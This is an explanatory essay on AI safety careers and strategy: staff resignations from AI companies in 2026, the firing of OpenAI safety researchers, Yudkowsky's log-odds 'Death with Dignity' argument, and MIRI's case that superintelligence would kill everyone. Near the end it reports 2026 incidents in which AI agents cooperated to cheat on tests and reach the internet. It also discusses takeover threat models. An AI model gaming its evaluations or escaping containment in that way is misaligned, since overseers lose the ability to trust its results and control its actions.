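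A company can also refuse to take part. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for a responsible leader includes a "self immolation" option, in which the company stops making its AI systems more capable and lets a rival overtake it. It could then devote all its staff and computers to safety and offer the results to whichever company ends up handing decisions to AI. Stopping would also show governments and competitors that it was serious.

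Rivals might not adopt the safety techniques they were offered, though Greenblatt and Larsen warn that companies have an interest in believing this. They also think companies are quite unlikely to offer the techniques, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

They nevertheless find it quite plausible that people will look back on stopping as the obviously right choice. They compare stopping with refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was obviously right even though the Nazis would have replaced each objector with someone less scrupulous.

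The Holocaust comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks "somebody else would do it" is an excuse in itself. It is less helpful for deciding whether a careful developer should stop, because the developer claims to be making AI safer, while people who took part in the Holocaust were not making it safer for the victims. The Holocaust was also a certain wrong, whereas people dispute how large the risk of AI takeover is. Whether someone finds the analogy persuasive will depend on whether they think the careful company really does lower the risk or is deceiving itself.

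Invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose the risk of takeover is 25% if the careful leader carries on and 40% if a careless rival takes over the lead. If the leader stops and its research lowers the rival's risk to 30%, the world is still worse off, unless stopping also persuades governments to slow everyone down. If a slowdown would cut the risk to 10%, stopping breaks even when it has a 25% chance of bringing one about:

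0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%

If the rival ignores the research, the leader needs a 50% chance for stopping to be worthwhile, twice what it would otherwise need. Greenblatt and Larsen say the belief that it will be ignored may be self-serving.

An employee can't decide for the company whether to stop, but she should consider the question before joining. If she would only work for a developer that might stop, she probably won't find one. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 and OpenAI's pauses are much smaller steps than stopping.

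### Resignations and dissent in 2026

Employees can also try to change a company's policy. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, gives one of the fullest accounts of such an attempt in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). He spent months opposing a contract that he feared would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page alternative with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and sent it to the head of DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. The staff never replied to Turner, and he learned from a group chat that Google had signed the contract.

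He wasn't alone. About 600 Google employees signed a petition against classified work, according to Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. Under the contract, the system isn't intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but Google can't veto the government's lawful decisions. Turner's experience is discouraging for staff who hope to stop a deal their leaders want. It is less relevant to Shlegeris's ten, who would deliberately avoid fights of that size.

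Turner also resigned for a different reason. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, left over current military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse. Neither resignation should count as evidence of takeover risk. However, Turner told an interviewer in October that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down unilaterally, according to *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (NDTV, 2026).

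Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September over the risk of AI takeover. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

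Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* interview. He concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what it would do as the pressure grew (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*). His departure is therefore evidence of what an informed insider expects, not of misconduct he witnessed.

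In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates almost in full, he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. His question directly challenges the baseline argument for minimal plans. A defender of such plans can answer that a researcher could install safeguards while demanding a slowdown.

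Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed.

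Leaving gave Coxon a large audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with him, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge in public attention to AI risk, but also credit calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. The summer's hacking incidents had made the public more receptive too, so Coxon's effect is hard to estimate. His colleagues' agreement probably helped, because a company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled more easily than its own head of alignment science.

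Researchers whose work is less publicised, or who leave after dozens of others have, shouldn't expect the same response. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote in February that the world was "in peril", but he gave few specifics and said he hoped to study poetry. Landymore suggests that such resignation letters are sometimes meant to clear the writer of blame and to advertise the writer or a new company.

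Their financial choices are relevant to that suspicion. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and said he was leaving the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that in November he pledged to donate his equity, presumably shares he had earned at OpenAI. Turner said he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. None of this proves that their forecasts are right, but it makes self-promotion for money a poor explanation.

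Staying has risks too. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

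OpenAI's research leaders give a different account in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes at length. They say that an investigation found the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI didn't describe the breach, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, a researcher whose job is to help outsiders needs to know exactly what she may share, preferably in writing.

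Wiblin is more hopeful. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that pressure from staff, journalists and experts has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, partly because companies fear losing employees who decide they work for the bad guys. One of his examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated privately. It would have let only the Commerce Secretary ask a court to stop a dangerous training run, and each order would have expired after 45 days. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws, but Wiblin thinks states would still be unable to halt training themselves, which was his main concern.

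### Biases on both sides

People deciding whether to stay usually have a salary, friends and a reputation at stake. In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one commenter listed ten biases that might lead people to work on surviving the race for bad reasons. They include wealth, wanting to be important or to have some control over large events, fear of looking weird to friends, being unable to do nothing, and annoyance at critics who make them feel bad. The commenter suspected that the wish to feel important or in control was a bigger obstacle than money.

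Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing his reasons in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He argues that if staff believe their company is the most likely to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. The belief also depends on rivals being bad, and he became less comfortable with his own work as his opinion of Anthropic's competitors improved. He says he didn't fully recognise his motivated reasoning until he had left.

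He gives Anthropic much credit for its alignment research, for bringing in outside evaluators and for delaying a training run. But he believes it significantly accelerated the race and that its hostile view of rivals and of China made cooperation harder. These are one former employee's judgements, and neither he nor his colleagues can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. He also changed his mind during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, who will have had their own biases.

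Critics of the companies also face suspicion. In the same forum discussion, a commenter argued that people who claim they can build safe AGI but won't defend the claim against strong technical criticism don't hold a respectable position. The person who listed the ten biases replied that this sounded "more tribally biased" than usual. The commenter answered that they were upset, not tribal. Under Shlegeris's post, another reader noted that resigning over safety sounds better than resigning over poor performance.

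People who favour leaving the labs or halting AI development can have other bad reasons. They may care more about avoiding complicity than about lowering the risk, or they may want the approval of pessimistic friends. Those who have given up a fortune may find it painful to conclude that the danger was smaller than they thought.

Finding a bias doesn't settle the argument. The commenter who made the list had met researchers who understood the case that alignment is hard and sincerely rejected parts of it. They could be fooling themselves about one thing while still reasoning honestly about another. A researcher can check for bias by imagining good news that goes against her choice. An employee could ask whether she would be glad to learn that a rival had become more careful than her company, and someone who has resigned could ask whether he would be glad to learn that his old team had made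 the company much safer.

### Questions to answer before deciding

Before joining, a researcher should find out:

- Would the company fill the post without me, and with whom? If there is an equally good candidate, the case for joining is mostly a case for the salary.
- What has the safety team changed in the past year that slowed somebody else down? Current staff should be able to name an example. If they can't, the job will probably be limited to measures that nobody minds.
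- What would the company do if my work succeeded? The answer may be to release a stronger model sooner.
- Who can stop me from publishing or from talking to outside safety groups, and will the company put the rules in writing?

While she stays, she should ask:

- What would make me leave? She should write down a specific event, such as the company dropping a safeguard it had called essential, and give the note to a friend outside the company, who will find it easier to notice when the event has happened.
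- Do I say in public what I say to colleagues? Hubinger and Marks did. If she can't, the company gets the benefit of her reputation without the cost of her opinion.
- Has my estimate of the risk changed since I joined, and did evidence change it or company?

Before leaving, she should ask:

- How many capable people will still be doing this work? Leaving a team of three costs more than leaving a team of a hundred.
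- Do I know something that the public or a regulator should hear? If so, she needs legal advice before she resigns, since she may lose access to the evidence or have signed an agreement that limits what she can say.
- Could colleagues act with me? Ten people who threaten to leave together over one specific demand may get more than ten who resign separately over a year.
- What will I do next? If the answer is research at an organisation with less access and less computing power, she should compare that work with what she could still do inside. Someone who leaves capabilities work has an easier decision, because stopping that work is itself part of the benefit.

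## What pessimists do instead: raising small odds of survival

Researchers who turn down or resign from jobs at AI companies still have to find other work, and the choice is hardest for those who expect every approach to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI advised them in a forum post on 1 April 2022, titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He thought advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone, but he recommended working to improve the odds of survival without expecting to win.

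### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky was partly worried about morale. When the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it leaves it close to zero, which gives people little reason to keep trying. He suggested that they aim for something they could achieve, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his example, it would be more dignified for someone to warn the managers of a dangerous AI project, even if the managers thought up reasons to go ahead, than for nobody to try. The warning also makes survival a little more likely, since the managers might listen. So Yudkowsky measured dignity by how much an action improves the odds of survival, on a logarithmic scale.

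The date led some readers to take the post as a joke. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and the post's last question and answer were jokes. MIRI had not given up, and its staff did not all share Yudkowsky's estimate. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers had given estimates of the chance of disaster ranging from 66% to 98%.

Yudkowsky also thought that fear of doom makes people reason badly. Someone whose plan works only if alignment turns out to be easy may start acting as though it is easy, reasoning that otherwise everyone dies. To him, dignity meant "going on mentally living in the world you think is reality", however sad that world is.

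Other people become desperate. If everyone is about to die, even a tiny chance of success can seem to justify lying, sabotage or violence. One reader parodied this reasoning as starting a world war for a 2% chance of aligning AI. Yudkowsky argued that such acts don't work in real life, and that people who think they have found an exception are usually wrong, often about whether the act would help at all. These acts also destroy the trust that everyone else needs to cooperate. A person who aims for dignity is less tempted, because she doesn't need a plan that saves the world by itself, and most people already consider lying and violence undignified.

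This protection has limits. A commenter argued that people should break ethical rules for even a 1 in 100,000 improvement in the odds. If the improvement is real, Yudkowsky's measure gives no reason to refuse, so his defence depends on the claim that people can't reliably identify such cases. That claim is plausible, since it is much easier to do great damage than to solve alignment.

### Counting progress in log-odds

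The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance of survival, for example, means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. If *p* is the chance of survival, then

log-odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds.

- Going from 1% to 2% raises the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, which adds log₂(99/49), or about 1.01 bits.
- Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds from 1 to 51/49, which adds log₂(51/49), or about 0.06 bits.

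Both changes add one percentage point. The next table shows how much one bit is worth from different starting points.

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A person who cares only about whether humanity survives should judge policies by the probability of survival, because each added percentage point is an extra one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone lives, whatever the starting odds. Using log-odds instead often makes no difference, since they rise whenever probability does. But the two measures can conflict when someone averages over uncertain outcomes. Suppose one policy leaves a certain 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to leave 0.1% or 1%. The second is better, with an overall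 chance of 0.55%. But its average log-odds are about −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the first, so someone who maximised average log-odds would pick the worse policy.

In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that people should aim for probability in the long run, but he recommended log-odds in the short run, while the chance is still tiny. He compared this to betting. A gambler who stakes everything on a 51% chance to double her money makes a profit on average, but if she does it ten times in a row, she has about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. Someone who expects many more opportunities should look for modest gains that build on one another.

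Log-odds make it easier to see how such gains add up. If seven projects each double the odds of survival, starting from a 1% chance, together they raise the chance to 56%. The first adds about 1 percentage point and the seventh about 17, although the seventh would have added only 1 if it had come first. Anyone who judged each project separately by percentage points would have rejected all seven. Real projects may not combine this way, since two monitoring systems that catch the same misbehaviour help little more than one.

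People who disagree about the danger can also use log-odds to discuss what a piece of research achieved. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disliked most of Yudkowsky's post, praised it for this. He imagined a great research success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's estimate falls by ten percentage points and Yudkowsky's by only one, but in log-odds the gains are similar, at 1.17 and 1.01 bits.

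Christiano gave a simple model in which this agreement is exact. Suppose researchers succeed if the quality of their work exceeds some threshold *T*, which nobody knows how to reach reliably. If quality follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with average *m* and spread *s*, the natural log-odds of success are (*m* − *T*)/*s*. Raising *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log-odds, whatever *T* is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about *T* would therefore agree on how much the research raises the log-odds of success.

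### Playing to one's outs

Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely may still doubt her own pessimism. Suppose she is 90% sure of a bleak view on which the chance of survival is 1%, and gives the other 10% to a hopeful view on which it is 50%. One project would double the odds of survival only if the bleak view is right, raising the chance from 1% to about 2%. Another would double the odds only if the hopeful view is right, raising the chance from 50% to about 67%. Weighted by her confidence in each view, the first project raises her overall chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points and the second by 1.7. She should choose the second, even though she thinks the view it depends on is probably wrong.

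The main reply to Yudkowsky also asks people to look for ways to win. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took his slogan from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a card that would rescue a losing player. The player should plan for drawing it even if that is unlikely. Ladish thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the attitude differed. To him, "dying with dignity" suggested a terminally ill patient accepting death, while a card player keeps trying until the game is over. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail.

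Several commenters pointed out that card players know what is in their deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. A person who overlooks some of them may conclude that a reckless scheme is the only hope. Another commenter imagined a hundred people each playing to their own outs and often getting in one another's way. Ladish replied that the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He admitted that he didn't know of any outs himself and was working on things that an out might require.

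His advice also risks encouraging the convenient assumptions that Yudkowsky warned about. A commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can assume something unlikely about once before it becomes a bad idea. This is because the chances multiply. Suppose a plan adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival if its assumptions hold, and takes away 0.2 points if they don't, perhaps because it wastes good people's time. On average, the plan helps only if the chance that all its assumptions hold is above about 2%.

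| Assumptions, each 20% likely and independent | Chance that all hold | Average effect on survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 20% | +1.84 points |
| Two | 4% | +0.21 points |
| Three | 0.8% | −0.12 points |

Ladish distinguished convenient assumptions from things that have to go right on any path to survival. If survival needs both a technical solution and a government that will use it, a researcher can reasonably work on the solution while doubting that the government will use it, as long as her work doesn't make things worse if the solution goes unused.

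In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer raises a different worry, based on the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens something unimaginably terrible. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a naive calculation favours paying because the stakes are so high. Speyer argues that if humanity's chance of survival is minuscule, devoting a life to raising it because the future could be wonderful may be the same mistake. He also notes that a small chance can be worth acting on, as with wearing a seat belt on a short drive, and that a person's overall estimate should be less extreme than the one her favourite theory gives, because the theory may be wrong.

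### How this differs from a minimal plan

Pessimists and people who write minimal plans both accept bad conditions and look for small gains. The title of Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* alludes to Yudkowsky's post, although Karnofsky thinks humanity could survive while handling AI badly. Measured in log-odds, the two sides can value the same plan similarly. In the invented example used earlier for a halt, a minimal plan cut the risk without a halt from 45% to 30% for a moderate, and from 97% to 95% for a pessimist. Those gains are 0.93 and 0.77 bits. So a pessimist may reject such a plan even if she values its gain, because she fears it will reduce the chance of a halt, which provides most of her hope in that example.

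Candour about the odds doesn't reliably distinguish the two approaches. Yudkowsky's title mentions death, but some minimal plans are also frank about the danger, and a plan that isn't frank could become so with one added sentence.

Yudkowsky's rule about assumptions is a better test, though some minimal plans pass it. Most of Hobbhahn's assumptions are far from comforting. His assumption that governments won't act in time is more suspect, because it makes technical researchers' skills look like the ones that matter. MIRI's preferred outcome also depends on several unlikely things, since rival governments must agree to a halt, enforce it and maintain it for decades.

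In both cases, a reader can ask what the work achieves if its assumptions are wrong. A campaign for a halt may still produce better regulation if the halt never comes. Among the measures in minimal plans, monitoring is more likely than a handoff to still be useful if the plan's assumptions are wrong.

The two approaches can also help the same people, even though a minimal plan tells a developer how to continue and MIRI wants developers to stop. In Yudkowsky's example, someone warns a project's managers, which would help the developer if they listened. MIRI also helped set up a shared office and other support for groups including Shlegeris's Redwood Research, and often encourages engineers to apply there.

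A developer can complete a minimal plan and then cite it to make the remaining risk look acceptable. That is harder to do with Yudkowsky's aim of raising the odds of survival, because the work is never finished. But an auditor can't check whether a company has acted with what he calls dignity.

### MIRI's move from research to advocacy

MIRI's choices show how pessimists apply this reasoning. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He decided he had been wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and the staff spent the next two years looking for something more promising.

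In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would now take priority over research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. It had also become more hopeful about governments. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article calling for a worldwide shutdown was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week, and at a US Senate forum that year, the majority leader asked each guest to estimate the chance of doom.

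MIRI conceded that policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. It was applying the reasoning of "Death with Dignity" to its budget. The decision also shows why estimates are worth revising, because MIRI had long assumed that an international ban was hopeless. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he had thought the same until friends told him that people outside the technology industry liked the idea, and that it would "lack dignity" not even to say what ought to be done.

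Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities and thought research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. She expected technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter wanted more researchers with original approaches, estimating that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find one. A field can look stuck until somebody drops a wrong assumption. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

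In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager explained how the organisation would campaign. MIRI (2024) wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, and thinks politicians will weaken any law unless they believe their own children would die. It therefore chose to state its full position and accept that some officials might stop inviting it to meetings. It complained that many people at more cautious organisations agree with it in private but soften their message in public. This complaint applies to people who write minimal plans and would prefer a halt but don't say so.

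MIRI also chose not to focus on demonstrating frightening AI abilities, partly because it believes that by the time anyone can demonstrate the worst ones, it will be too late. If that is right, the public has to act on argument alone, so it matters whether the argument justifies MIRI's confidence.

### The book and the case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, the book that MacAskill reviewed. The case, which MIRI also sets out in *The Problem*, has four main steps:

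1. AI will not stop at human ability. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very likely be wrong, because developers train modern systems without being able to specify or check what they end up wanting.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, without any need for hatred. It might simply reshape the planet for its own purposes and leave it uninhabitable.

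*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, not that somebody will build it. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that in October 2026 Soares put the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%, and said "I don't think it's inevitable". The two estimates are compatible. For example, a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence in that time and a 95% chance that it then kills everyone would give a 57% chance of extinction.

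Critics object that a conclusion isn't nearly certain just because each of the four steps leading to it is very likely. If each step is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the conclusion is 66% likely. For the conclusion to be 95% likely, each step would have to be nearly 99% likely. MIRI replies that survival also requires many things to go right, as Bensinger argued against MacAskill. Both arguments rely on multiplying probabilities, so neither settles the matter without evidence about the particular steps.

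The fourth step is the most open to doubt. One critic accepted that making superintelligence safe would be hard and that AI might well end up in charge, but pointed out that an AI could win and still make a deal that leaves people alive. The critic thinks MIRI conflates the claim that AI will be hard to control with the much stronger claim that it will kill everybody.

A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy, who put the chance of doom below 20%, objected that MIRI rarely predicts anything new that would happen before the disaster, so nobody can test its theory until too late. Yudkowsky's usual answer is that endings can be easier to predict than the route to them. For example, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play. Another commenter added that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather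 in two months. But a third replied that a climate forecast for 2100 also implies forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike can say where the asteroid will be beforehand.

Chess programs have also beaten amateurs many times, but nobody has ever seen a superintelligence deal with humanity. The chess analogy supports the claim that people would lose a fight with a superintelligence, which few critics dispute, but it is not evidence about whether there would be one.

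Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts count against him somewhat. He expected a small group to write a self-improving program, and doubted that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, would lead anywhere. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, found it strange that the technology had changed completely while MIRI's conclusions had not. She also thought that training AI on human writing might give it some human values. A MIRI employee answered that Yudkowsky's argument never depended on the type of AI. If anything, he thought neural networks made matters worse, because their designers understand them less well than programs written by hand. This is a fair defence of the claim that alignment is hard, but it makes a 95% estimate harder to justify, because the details of how AI works can't be evidence for an argument that doesn't depend on them.

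On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's events, including the summer incidents in which agents cooperated to cheat on tests and reach the internet. MIRI deserves some credit, because it had long warned that AI systems would deceive people and learn to chase scores in unintended ways. But Hobbhahn and Shlegeris also expected such behaviour, and we can't tell from the incidents whether a 95% or a 20% estimate is nearer the truth.

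People can support a pause without being nearly certain of catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who has long been more hopeful than Yudkowsky, said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. The exact probability of catastrophe matters more to someone choosing between campaigning for a halt and working on safeguards, since MIRI puts the campaign first mainly because it is confident that safeguards will fail.
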